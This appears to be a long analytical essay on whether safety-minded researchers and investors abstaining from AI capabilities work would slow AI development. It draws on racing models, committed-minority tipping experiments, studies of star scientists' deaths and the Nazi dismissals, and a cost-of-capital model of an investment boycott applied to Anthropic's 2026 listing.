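Bostrom and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the problem that a harmful action becomes more likely when more people are each able to take it alone. In their example, one person would mistakenly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time, but with four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent. Whoever goes ahead tends to be the person who has underestimated the harm the most. For AI, this means that the most optimistic capable developer decides whether anyone builds a dangerous system, however many cautious developers drop out.

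Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position be more reluctant to act alone, for instance by asking whether a majority of the others would approve. In one version of their model with four people, each should act only if their estimate of the step's net benefit exceeds zero by a full standard deviation of their estimating error. But developers who see no danger also see no reason to adopt the rule. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, objects that unilateral action has often benefited humanity, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support their principle. This objection bears on whether people should hold back, but it does not change the odds that someone will go ahead.

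The reverse of the curse occurs when a project needs everyone's consent. A single pessimist can then block it, as when one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution. Someone who abstains from AI has no such veto unless they control something every developer needs.

The 35 per cent figure is too pessimistic if developers' decisions are linked, as they probably are. Developers read the same research, hire from the same universities and see the same accidents. If they always made the same decision, there would be a 90 per cent chance that all ten would abstain. Grace gives the example of eating sand, which almost everyone avoids without any agreement because they can see that it is a bad idea. Persuading people that AI is dangerous could likewise lead developers to abstain without an agreement. Tan doubts that even a serious accident would be enough to make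 them abstain, because the first to succeed would still get the reward.

Abstaining can delay transformative AI even if another developer eventually builds it. Suppose that ten developers would each build it at a random time in the next five years. On average, the first would finish about five and a half months before the second, so that would be the average delay if that first developer withdrew and the others kept to their schedules. If a developer chosen at random withdrew, the average delay would be only 17 days, since nine times out of ten someone else would have finished first anyway. With two developers, the corresponding delays would be twenty months and ten months.

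### When the most careful developers leave

Fewer competitors could make a race safer as well as slower. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams that differ in ability and choose how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down. The team with the best combination of ability and haste builds the first AI, and the AI then causes a disaster with a probability equal to the share of precautions that the team skipped. If no team knows how able it or its rivals are, the probability of disaster is:

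1 − μ/(en)

Here n is the number of teams, μ is the importance of ability relative to skipping precautions, and e is how badly each team wants the others not to win, from 0 to 1. The formula applies when μ is less than en; otherwise, teams take every precaution. With μ and e both at 1, five teams produce a disaster 80 per cent of the time, four teams 75 per cent and two teams 50 per cent. Each team in a smaller race is more likely to win, so it has more to lose from winning with an unsafe AI. However, adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to skip precautions.

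All the teams in this model have the same preferences, but the people who abstain from AI are unusually worried about it, so abstaining could leave AI to more reckless developers. Scott Alexander raised this concern on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would hurt the ones most capable of shame, which he identified as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook and Salesforce. He asked whether his readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. He stressed that he had invented these dates and that the real ones might be 2030 and 2060, in which case thirty more years of safety research might produce methods that even sceptics would use.

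Alexander accepts that abstention would cause a delay, four years in his example, but disputes whether the delay is worth having a less careful company in the lead. The answer depends partly on how far behind that company is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which presents a recent model, assumes a follower only six months behind the leader. If that is realistic, a leader's withdrawal gains much less time than in Alexander's example, for the same loss of care.

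The objection also applies only to careful people who have a real chance of affecting the outcome. Suppose one of the five teams in *Racing to the Precipice* takes every precaution regardless of the competition, and the other four behave as the formula predicts for a race of four. With μ and e both set to 1, the careful team wins about once in 5,000 races, so its departure would hardly matter. Losing a team that often wins and takes somewhat more care than its rivals would matter far more.

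One reply is that followers depend on leaders. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower gets part of its progress from the leader's advances, and loses this help if it overtakes the leader. A leader that slows down therefore leaves its rivals with less to copy. They may catch up quickly but then find it much harder to go further.

Grace replies that careful developers are not much use if nobody knows how to control a superhuman system, because it will be just as uncontrollable when thoughtful people switch it on. She suspects that people overrate the value of having someone with their own values in charge, though she admits she would still give a lot to be in the room. In *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, 307th, by contrast, believes that making AI safe will not be very hard for teams that take proper precautions, and therefore sees careless developers as a large part of the danger. Much of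 the disagreement about abstention comes from this disagreement about how hard the technical problem is. Who leads matters a great deal if developers can make AI safe by taking care, but time matters more if no method exists.

Careful people can also influence the winner after they drop out of the race. Grace built a model in which each developer divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. She chose numbers that seem to favour racing. Without safety work, AI in the model causes doom only 7 per cent of the time and locks in a mediocre future another 7 per cent. The rival puts everything into capabilities and is slightly more likely to misuse its victory. A developer's best choice is still to put everything into safety, even though this cuts its chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero.

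In a rough calculation where the best future is worth 1 and doom is worth 0, racing has an expected value of about 0.86. Concentrating on safety has an expected value of about 0.91, even though the rival is then certain to win, because the safety work brings the rival halfway to full safety. This result depends on the rival using that work and having fairly good intentions. It supports moving into safety research rather than leaving AI altogether. The benefit comes from making the rival's AI safer, since the rival is already working as fast as it can.

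A commenter on 307th's essay proposed that safety-minded companies stop their capabilities work but keep hiring capabilities researchers, so that nobody else could employ them. This would keep them from rivals only as long as someone was willing to pay their salaries.

### The loss of insiders

People who abstain may also give up influence over regulation. 307th argues that governments listen to warnings about AI mainly because leading AI researchers make them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

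Events in September 2026 give this argument some support. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. People listen to the four executives partly because they run AI companies. But if people like them had abstained, the race might have been less intense in the first place.

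Bostrom and colleagues describe a general version of the problem. A vote among everyone capable of taking a risky step is biased towards going ahead, because it leaves out people who thought the step was a bad idea and so never acquired the capability. They mention giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect, which is roughly what happens when a legislature regulates AI. Abstainers can then take part, but as citizens rather than as leading experts.

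Several people who replied to 307th thought the loss of influence was smaller than it looks. One pointed out that if many bright people decide that capabilities work is wrong, expert opinion has already begun to change, and they can earn respect and money in other fields. Another compared safety researchers at AI companies to people who join Shell to promote renewable energy. Critics say that such projects help oil companies win public acceptance for new drilling, and a well-funded safety department could help an AI company win acceptance in the same way. Safety researchers may therefore lend credibility to their employers as well as to their own warnings. This second commenter knew of no strong evidence on whether trying to change such companies from within does more good than harm.

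Alexander feared alienating the AI companies partly because they fund safety teams and let them study the latest models. He also thought that AI researchers might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. These risks come mainly from a public campaign, since someone who quietly turns down a job is unlikely to make many enemies.

### New companies and Chinese developers

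By 2026 many people were willing to start AI companies. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research laboratories founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion, an average of about $800 million each. Many of the founders are well-known researchers who left large technology companies. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab at a valuation of $12 billion.

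Leaving a frontier developer over safety can even add a competitor. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and raised $1 billion within four months. Its total reported funding has since reached $8 billion. The company says it will build only a safe superintelligence and plans to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. It may prove more careful than its rivals, but it is still trying to build the technology that abstainers want to delay.

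It would be easier for the new laboratories to replace a missing founder than a missing frontier developer. Fewer than 35 per cent of them had released a commercial product, and their combined $23 billion is less than a third of what Anthropic raised when it went public. If one of the largest companies closed, the new laboratories could hire its researchers within months, but they would need much more money to use its share of the world's chips.

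Chinese developers differ from other substitutes because a norm that spreads through the safety community's friendships, forums and donors has little influence on them. Alexander called China the biggest problem for any attempt to slow AI through American regulation, and added a Chinese superintelligence in 2048 to his invented timetable. The delay would depend on how far behind Chinese developers were and how fast they could advance without an American leader to learn from.

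Suppose that American developers are two years from transformative AI and all of them stop, leaving a Chinese rival six months behind. If the rival advances at the Americans' former pace, it finishes six months later than they would have. If it reaches the Americans' current level in six months but can then advance only half as fast as they did, the delay is two and a half years. The rival's ability to make new discoveries therefore matters much more than its starting position. These delays assume that every American developer stops. If only a small community abstains, most American developers carry on, and Chinese developers can keep learning from them.

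Grace questions whether foreign developers are as far out of reach as people assume. She wrote to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred replied, much as American researchers would have. She also notes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down together.

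## Experiments on committed minorities and stigmatised work

If a small community made capabilities research less respectable, people who don't share its fears might also avoid the work or demand higher pay for it. Grace thinks stigma can slow a field this way. One of her examples is research into human intelligence, though she is less sure what economic value that research would have had.

Researchers have tested parts of this idea. Some have measured how large a committed minority (a subgroup that keeps to its behaviour whatever the majority does) must be before everyone else follows it. Others have measured how much pay people give up to work for an employer they approve of, or how much extra they demand to work for one they disapprove of.

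### A minority that changed a name

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players were paired at random within their group. Both players in a pair saw the same photograph of a face and typed a name for it. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players learned what their partner had typed, but not who the partner was or how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

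Confederates of the researchers then began typing a different name and never gave it up. In five groups they made up less than 25 per cent of the members, and the old name survived. Players who tried the new name tended to go back, and by the last round only 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using it. In four other groups the confederates made up 25 to 27 per cent, and between 72 and 100 per cent of the ordinary players switched. In the remaining group they made up 31 per cent, and every ordinary player switched. Two of the ten groups differed by only one confederate, and most ordinary players switched only in the group with the extra one.

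Ten groups is a small sample. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, so the experiment shows only that the threshold lies somewhere between the two. Centola later said in Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that "at 24 percent" there is not much effect, but no group had a minority of that size.

### Why another model puts the threshold at 10 per cent

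Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold of about 25 per cent from a simple model in which each person remembers the last few names they heard and uses the one they heard most often. With a memory of about twelve names, the model correctly predicted 80 per cent of the players' choices.

Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, replace the simulation with equations. In their approach, a large group settles down when

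r = c + (1 − c)Φ(r)

Here c is the committed minority's share of the group, and r is the share of conversations in which a person hears the new name. Φ(r) is the chance that the new name makes up most of what an ordinary person remembers, which leads them to use it. With twelve memories and a minority of 20 per cent, fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary people use the new name at any moment, since someone who hears it in about a fifth of their conversations will rarely hear it seven times out of twelve. Each convert makes the new name slightly more common, which produces more converts, and once the minority passes 24.2 per cent, this continues until everyone has switched.

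Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, found a much lower threshold, about 10 per cent. In their model, a person who hears the new opinion twice in a row adopts it. After the first time they hold both opinions, and after the second they drop the old one.

Centola and colleagues say the two models differ only in this rule for choosing. In their own model, the threshold falls to just over 10 per cent if people remember only four names and rises to 40 per cent if they remember a hundred.

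Xie and colleagues recommend their model for opinions that people can change with little sacrifice. Leaving a career in AI is a large sacrifice, and people remember more than their last two conversations about it, so the higher threshold is probably the better guide. The safety community may not reach even the lower one if capabilities researchers really outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one. Falling short matters a lot in a large field because, in Xie and colleagues' model, the time needed to convert everyone grows exponentially with the size of the population below the threshold, but only logarithmically above it.

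A minority may need fewer people if it is unusually vocal. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) models activists who communicate far more than other people do. In the model, changing the consensus took about a tenth as many of these activists as randomly chosen committed people. A community that includes famous scientists and popular writers might therefore have more influence than its size suggests.

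### Later evidence and criticism

Nobody appears to have repeated the naming experiment with new groups of people, but Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, reviewed studies of how norms spread. They found an average tipping point of 24 per cent in models and 27 per cent in empirical work. The range was 10 to 43 per cent. However, these figures come from cases in which a minority position became the majority one, so we can't use them to estimate how often minorities of 25 per cent fail.

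Another review, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), gives an even wider range of published estimates, from 3.5 to 40 per cent. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes 20 to 30 per cent as typical but says thresholds depend on people's memories and who talks to whom.

The threshold also depends on how strongly a group favours the existing convention. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports a similar naming game between AI language models. The models favoured some names over others, and it took a larger committed minority to overturn a favoured name than a less favoured one. In groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct models, the bias was so strong that the group abandoned the less favoured name without any committed minority.

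In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) gradually changed what the members of small laboratory societies wanted, so that people had to weigh the benefit of abandoning a norm against the penalty for standing out. A threshold model, in which each person's willingness to break a norm depends on how many others have already broken it, correctly predicted the outcome in 96 per cent of the societies. When the members chose the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms survived. The people who started a change tended to be more tolerant of risk than the rest.

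This last experiment is closer to the situation in AI because it includes people who privately dislike what they are doing. A researcher with doubts about capabilities work may carry on because colleagues would think it odd to stop. If many researchers are in that position, visible refusals could have a large effect by showing them that they are not alone. The effect would be much smaller if most researchers like their work and think it is good for the world, because fewer of them would have hidden doubts.

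*Social tipping points are probably overrated*, an essay on how campaigners use this research, criticises Centola and his university for headlines such as "The 25 Percent Tipping Point for Social Change". But in the original paper, Centola and his colleagues write that they do not expect 25 per cent to be a universal value.

### When holding out pays

Players in the naming task had no reason to prefer the old name except that other people used it. The reward for holding out shrank as the new name spread, and anyone who still held out after the group had switched lost 10 cents a round. In AI, the reward for ignoring a norm against capabilities work may grow as the norm spreads, because a developer that ignores it has fewer competitors and, if enough researchers withdraw, those who remain can ask for higher pay.

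Medical Brief reported that Centola and colleagues had doubled and tripled the payments for keeping the old name, and that a minority could still overturn it. The paper and its supplement describe this only as a simulation. According to both, a committed minority needs to be only marginally larger to overturn a convention that people prefer. The equation above implies that it would have to grow by more than that. If the old name pays twice as much, people keep using it until about two-thirds of the names they remember are the new one. With twelve memories, that raises the threshold from 24 per cent to roughly 40 per cent. If the old name paid ten times as much, people would keep it until the new one made up more than ten-elevenths of the names they remembered.

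Prestige does work somewhat like the naming task, because researchers want their colleagues' respect, and what earns respect depends on what other people admire. A norm against capabilities work could therefore spread more easily among academics, who compete for reputation, than among companies, which compete for customers. But even academics have more at stake than players in a naming game, because many would have to give up grants or research they enjoy, as signatories of the 1980s pledge against missile-defence research did.

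Unlike abstainers, the confederates also stayed in the group, taking part in every round and using the new name with everyone they met. A person who quits an AI company may be heard once, when they leave, and then talks less often with the colleagues they need to persuade.

### Pay and disapproval

Stigma could slow AI by making researchers more expensive to hire, even if it changed no one's mind about the danger. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested whether an employer's good works make workers cheaper to hire. She advertised real short-term jobs on two online marketplaces, told a random selection of workers about the employer's social responsibility, and recorded the lowest pay they would accept. In the first experiment, the message only marginally reduced what workers asked for on average, but it had a significant effect on the best performers,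 who gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. In the second, workers who received the message bid 44 per cent less for the same job.

The second result implies that an employer without the good reputation would have to pay about 79 per cent more to get the same workers (1/0.56 ≈ 1.79). But these were brief freelance jobs, and moral approval may not explain the discount. Burbano told Columbia Business School that even purely self-interested workers prefer responsible employers, because a company that treats the community well seems more likely to treat its staff well. Frontier developers can offer staff that reassurance by paying them generously.

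The finding could also help some AI companies. A developer known for taking safety seriously might be able to pay researchers less than its rivals do, and Burbano's first experiment suggests that the savings could be largest for the best researchers, who are the hardest to replace. Stigma would then raise the cost of AI research as a whole only if it attached to all frontier developers, including the careful ones.

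Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, studied disapproval directly, using surveys, laboratory experiments and administrative records. They found that work people consider immoral pays more, both in the records and in the experiments, where they could test whether immorality caused the difference. People who mind immoral behaviour least are more likely to take such work. Others seem reluctant mainly because they don't want to be involved, and less because they are concerned about the consequences. People with that motive may refuse a job in AI even if they know that someone else will take it, but this doesn't make them harder to replace.

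An employer only has to offer enough extra pay to attract the number of people it needs. If a company wants 500 researchers and 1,000 qualified people have no objection to the work, it can fill the jobs at the usual pay however strongly everyone else disapproves. Carpenter and co-authors found a similar effect in a laboratory labour market where some firms had riskier jobs than others. The riskier firms had to pay more, but the difference shrank when workers could move between firms, because the people who minded risk least took the risky jobs.

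A frontier developer could probably afford a large pay premium. Suppose, for illustration, that one employs 4,000 researchers and engineers at an average of $1 million a year. If stigma raised their pay by 20 per cent, the company would spend an extra $800 million a year, which is less than the $1 billion that Safe Superintelligence raised within four months of its founding. A premium of 79 per cent, as in Burbano's second experiment, would cost about $3.2 billion a year.

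The simple model of delay gives a rough estimate of what a pay premium could achieve across the whole field. If salaries are a third of research costs, a 20 per cent premium makes research about 7 per cent more expensive, and developers who refuse to increase their budgets do about 6 per cent less of it. If transformative AI is five years away at a constant rate of progress, and λ is 0.5, the delay is about two months. If the rate of progress grows by 0.5 a year, the delay is at most about 24 days. Both delays are more than twice the corresponding delays from losing 5 per cent of researchers and replacing half of them. But they require nearly everyone in the field to feel the stigma, and developers could avoid them entirely by spending 7 per cent more.

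Stigma might also change who does the work. In their study's public registry entry, Brun, Schneider and Weber (2020) warn that it may be bad for society if the people least troubled by immoral behaviour end up in the jobs that can do the most harm. This supports 307th's fear that abstention would leave AI to people who don't worry about it, and adds a reason to think that higher pay would not bring the worried people back.

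### Whether to shun capabilities researchers

Some members of the safety community think declining these jobs is not enough, and would also withhold friendship and status from people who take them. They find it strange to chat politely at parties with someone whose work they believe could kill everyone. One compared such researchers to lobbyists for the nuclear arms industry. He argued that social pressure from admired friends changes behaviour, and said it had helped persuade him to become vegan.

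He also suggested a milder version. Many people say they are working on capabilities only to learn skills they will later use for safety. The community could give them credit for this only if they made specific commitments in advance, much as some company founders pledge part of their future profits to charity. Others preferred to tell capabilities researchers plainly that their work is harmful while staying on good terms with them.

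Opponents of shunning replied that the safety community is much smaller than the field it would be shunning, and that leading machine-learning researchers have their own friends and admirers and would hardly notice. They argued that those who did notice might turn against safety research, and that the community would lose contact with the staff who set up safety teams inside AI companies. In a comment that Grace quotes, Byrnes similarly predicted that campaigns to regulate AI research would fail and would lead AI researchers to see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

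Grace objects to describing pressure for caution as a betrayal of friends in the industry. She argues that many AI researchers take the danger seriously themselves, and that none of them has a moral right to put the world at risk. She accepts that they might retaliate, but treats this as a practical risk to weigh like any other. She also points out that people outside the safety community could press for a slowdown without endangering that community's friendships with AI researchers.

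The models of committed minorities support the fear of isolation. If a minority of 10 per cent mixes freely, other people hear its view in 10 per cent of their conversations. If its members have half of their conversations with one another, that share falls to less than 6 per cent. Mistry and colleagues likewise found that divisions between communities make it harder for a committed minority to change the general view. Shunning creates such a division and cuts the minority off from the people it most needs to persuade.

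Shunning could be more effective within the safety community, where members care about one another's approval. One participant in the debate guessed that at least a fifth of the community already considered ordinary capabilities work terrible. If so, that share is much closer to the experimental threshold than the community's share of the AI industry is. A norm against capabilities work could plausibly stop some members from joining AI companies, though the companies might hire others instead.

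## Studies of fields that lost leading scientists and industries that lost investors

People who quit AI choose when to leave, which makes it hard to measure the effect of their departure. If a project slows after its leading researcher resigns, the resignation may have caused the slowdown, or the researcher may have resigned because the project was already failing. Economists avoid this problem by studying losses unrelated to how the research was going, such as sudden deaths and the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish professors.

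### After a star scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, all aged 67 or younger and still doing research. Each scientist had an average of 47 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools, 5,267 in all. The economists matched almost every coauthor with a scientist of similar career age and output whose own eminent coauthor was still alive. The two groups' output had followed the same path until the death, so any gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the death.

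The coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 per cent when papers in frequently cited journals were given more weight. The decline took three or four years to become statistically significant, and the economists found no sign of a recovery. They suggest that the ‌delay occurred because colleagues take a while to use up a star's last ideas, and grants already awarded fund them for several years.

The economists conclude that the stars were a source of ideas that their colleagues could not replace. The largest losses were among people who worked on similar topics to the star, and among coauthors of the most heavily cited stars. Interrupted projects do not explain most of the losses, since the average coauthor had last published with the star more than nine years earlier, and recent coauthors did not lose significantly more than others. Coauthors also did not lose more if the star had connections to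 the panels that award government grants.

A 5 to 8 per cent fall in the output of 47 coauthors equals the work of two to four average coauthors. The stars had published about 1.6 times as many papers as their average coauthor, partly because they were older, so the indirect loss may be larger than the loss of the star's own work.

But the study only followed people who had worked with a star, so it could not detect whether anyone else did more research as a result. The economists suspected that others might, writing in a passage quoted by MIT News that when one circle of researchers shrinks, "another might expand to slowly take its place".

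### Outsiders take over

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested that suspicion by following topics as well as people. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active, many of them after a long illness. They used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with about 31,000 subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. A typical subfield contained only about 76 papers when its eminent scientist died, and they excluded that scientist's own papers from the comparison.

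After a star scientist died, former coauthors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the star's subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Coauthors had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the subfield's total output grew by about 5 per cent, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. The coauthors' losses are much larger here than in *Superstar Extinction*, which counted their papers on every subject, so some of them probably moved to other topics.

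The new papers came mainly from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. Many were important. Outsiders published about 38 per cent more papers that ranked in the most cited 1 per cent, but no more that ranked in the least cited quarter. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to compete with a star scientist. More of them entered when the field had lost an especially accomplished star. The stars are unlikely to have blocked outsiders deliberately, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a grant panel and only three had edited a journal.

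However, the newcomers did not publish more in total. They wrote more papers in the star's subfield and fewer in the subfields they came from, so they replaced the lost papers in one subfield at the expense of others. The life sciences as a whole may still have recovered some of the loss, since a university might have given the star's job to someone who would otherwise have left research. Neither study covers what happened to these jobs.

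Whether a refusal delays AI depends on which work goes undone. If transformative AI depends on one line of research, such as larger language models, companies can keep it going by hiring from the rest of computer science. The total number of researchers might fall, but other research would slow down instead. The replacement fraction for that line of research could then be close to one, even though it is much lower for science as a whole.

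Losing a leading scientist could even speed up a field. The subfields that grew most after a leading scientist died were those in which that scientist's influence had been declining. If an eminent AI researcher who worries about the technology also defends an outdated method, their departure might encourage colleagues to try something better. That is less likely in a company that already pays people to look for better methods.

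Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their results to industrial research or to fields that depend on costly equipment. When newcomers need such equipment, whoever controls it will probably favour insiders. The economists found effects of similar size in subfields that rely on large clinical trials, but they had too few of these subfields to be confident. A frontier developer also decides who may use its chips, so a brilliant outsider can't simply take up an abandoned project. But the company can assign another employee to it the next day, which a university department can't easily do.

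### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, and German universities lost many scientists at once. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) calculates that the government dismissed 18.3 per cent of the country's mathematics professors within two years. Those dismissed included John von Neumann and Richard Courant, two of the leading mathematicians of the time. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost none.

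Waldinger used this difference to measure how much professors matter to their students. He collected records of everyone who earned a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938 and compared students in departments that lost professors with students in departments that didn't. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors.

Waldinger found that a fall of one standard deviation in a department's quality made its students 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertation in a leading journal and 10 points less likely ever to become full professors. A fall of that size is roughly the difference between a department better than five-sixths of the others and an average one. The fall also reduced students' lifetime citations by about 6, when the average student received about 11. Universities could not quickly fill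 most of the vacant posts, so the harm continued until at least 1938.

The professors who kept their jobs fared better than the students. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger found no evidence that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany became less productive after losing good colleagues in their own department. Another version of the paper reports that professors depend strongly on the quality of their coauthors, wherever those coauthors work. This agrees with *Superstar Extinction* and suggests that established researchers depend more on people who share their ideas than on colleagues in their department.

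Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effect of losing scientists with the effect of losing buildings and equipment to wartime bombing. Losing 10 per cent of the scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10 per cent of the buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect was temporary. The comparison suggests that people are harder to replace than equipment, though science in the 1930s and 1940s relied on equipment far less than AI does now.

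These studies measure Germany's loss, which was greater than the loss to mathematics as a whole because most of the dismissed mathematicians emigrated and many continued their research. More of them settled in the United States than anywhere else, and aid organisations in Britain and America helped them find posts. Similarly, when an AI researcher leaves one company for a rival, the company loses their work but the field keeps it. The field loses their work only if they leave AI altogether, as other fields lost the work of scientists who died.

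The damage to students also takes a long time to affect the rest of a field. A student who earned a weaker doctorate in 1935 would have done most of their research over the next three decades. If leading AI researchers had refused to train students in 2005, the field might have had fewer experts by 2020. Refusing to train students in 2026 would have little effect if transformative AI is only five years away.

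### How much would AI lose?

Studies of star scientists give a rough way to estimate what AI would lose if a few leading researchers left. Suppose 20 stars leave a field of 4,000 researchers. Each star contributes 1.6 times as much as an ordinary researcher and has 47 close colleagues, whose output falls by 6.5 per cent. The field loses the equivalent of 93 ordinary researchers, or about 2.3 per cent of its labour. If transformative AI is five years away at a constant rate of progress, λ is 0.5 and nobody replaces the lost work, the delay is about three weeks. The delay would be about the same if 200 ordinary researchers left and others replaced half of their work.

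The length of the delay depends heavily on how concentrated talent is. If each of the 20 stars contributed as much as 20 ordinary researchers, the field would lose about 10 per cent of its labour, and the delay would be about three and a half months. If the rate of progress grew by 0.5 a year, the delay would be six weeks at most. Outsiders can't easily tell which figure is more realistic for AI, because a company knows which of its staff contribute most but has good reason not to tell its rivals.

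Both estimates are probably too high for a field that is only five years from its goal. The coauthors of the stars who died lost little in the first three years, and much of the estimated loss in AI is similarly delayed. Close colleagues at an AI company also see one another's code and experiments every day, so they may already know most of what a departing star could have taught them. But a star who resigns in protest can persuade colleagues to leave too.

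OpenAI lost a group of researchers who doubted that it would develop AI safely. They founded Anthropic in 2021, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts. OpenAI still released ChatGPT the next year, and Anthropic released Claude a few months later. OpenAI might have moved faster if the group had stayed, but by leaving they gave it a new competitor, as Sutskever did later.

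### How a boycott makes money more expensive

Refusing to invest in a company can slow it down by raising its cost of capital, the yearly return investors expect on their money. When some investors sell their shares or refuse to buy any, other investors have to hold those shares, and they will do so only if the price falls. The company then raises less money from each new share it sells, and some of its plans may no longer be worth the cost.

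A small discount is usually enough to persuade other investors to buy a boycotted company's shares, because someone with 1 per cent of their savings in the company takes very little extra risk by raising that to 1.01 per cent. The boycott also lowers the price without changing the company's expected profits, which makes the shares a better bargain for anyone who doesn't agree with the boycotters' objections.

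A standard model of how investors trade risk against return gives the size of the effect. If investors who hold a share b of all invested money refuse to buy a company's shares, the return that everyone else requires rises by:

γσ²w × b/(1 − b)

Here w is the company's share of the total value of all investments, γ (gamma) measures how strongly investors dislike risk, and σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of the company's returns that movements in other investments do not explain. Investors can't get rid of this risk by buying other shares, so they want a higher return for holding more of it.

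In this example, a company makes up 1 per cent of all investments, γ is 3 and σ is 40 per cent a year. Investors normally require a return of 9 per cent and expect profits to grow by 5 per cent a year indefinitely. The share price is then the coming year's profit per share divided by 4 per cent, the difference between the two rates. The last column of the table applies the fall in price to a sale of $79 billion of new shares, about what Anthropic sold to the public in November 2026.

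| Share of invested money that refuses | Rise in required return (percentage points) | Fall in share price | Money lost on the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.1% | $0.1 billion |
| 10% | 0.05 | 1.3% | $1.0 billion |
| 20% | 0.12 | 2.9% | $2.3 billion |
| 50% | 0.48 | 10.7% | $8.5 billion |

Even the boycott in the first row would need far more money than a small community has. If a company worth $1.3 trillion makes up 1 per cent of all investments, then 1 per cent of investors' money is also $1.3 trillion. A boycott by people with $10 billion between them would cost the company less than $1 million on the whole share sale, which it could make up by selling a few thousand more shares.

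A boycott of the entire AI industry would work better, because the remaining investors could not spread their risk as easily. Suppose AI companies make up a fifth of all investments and σ for the group is 20 per cent. Each boycotter then has five times as much effect on the required return. If investors holding a fifth of all invested money joined the boycott, share prices across the industry would fall by about 13 per cent. But they would have to give up a fifth of the market, which few pension funds could easily justify to their members.

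These figures come from theory, and real markets may react more strongly. Investors may need time to find the money to buy what others sell, and a well-publicised boycott could convince them that tougher regulation is coming. Such effects are hard to separate in practice. Buyers of tobacco shares, for example, may demand a high return because they expect smokers to sue or because other investors avoid the industry.

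The model also treats every boycotter as someone who would otherwise have bought new shares. Most share trading is between investors, and the company gets nothing from it. Someone who sells shares in a listed AI company takes no money from its research. The sale can hurt the company only by lowering the price of shares it issues later or gives to staff as pay.

### Anthropic's stock-market listing

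Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. It had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share, but strong demand led it to charge $83. According to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), it also increased the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million, most of them new. The extra shares were worth almost $13 billion. Buyers could therefore easily have replaced a few billion dollars that others withheld.

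Anthropic could have asked for an even higher price. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, 17 per cent above what the first buyers had paid. Selling its 956 million new shares at the closing price would have raised about $13.5 billion more. That is more than the $8.5 billion that a boycott by half of the world's investors would have cost it in the model above.

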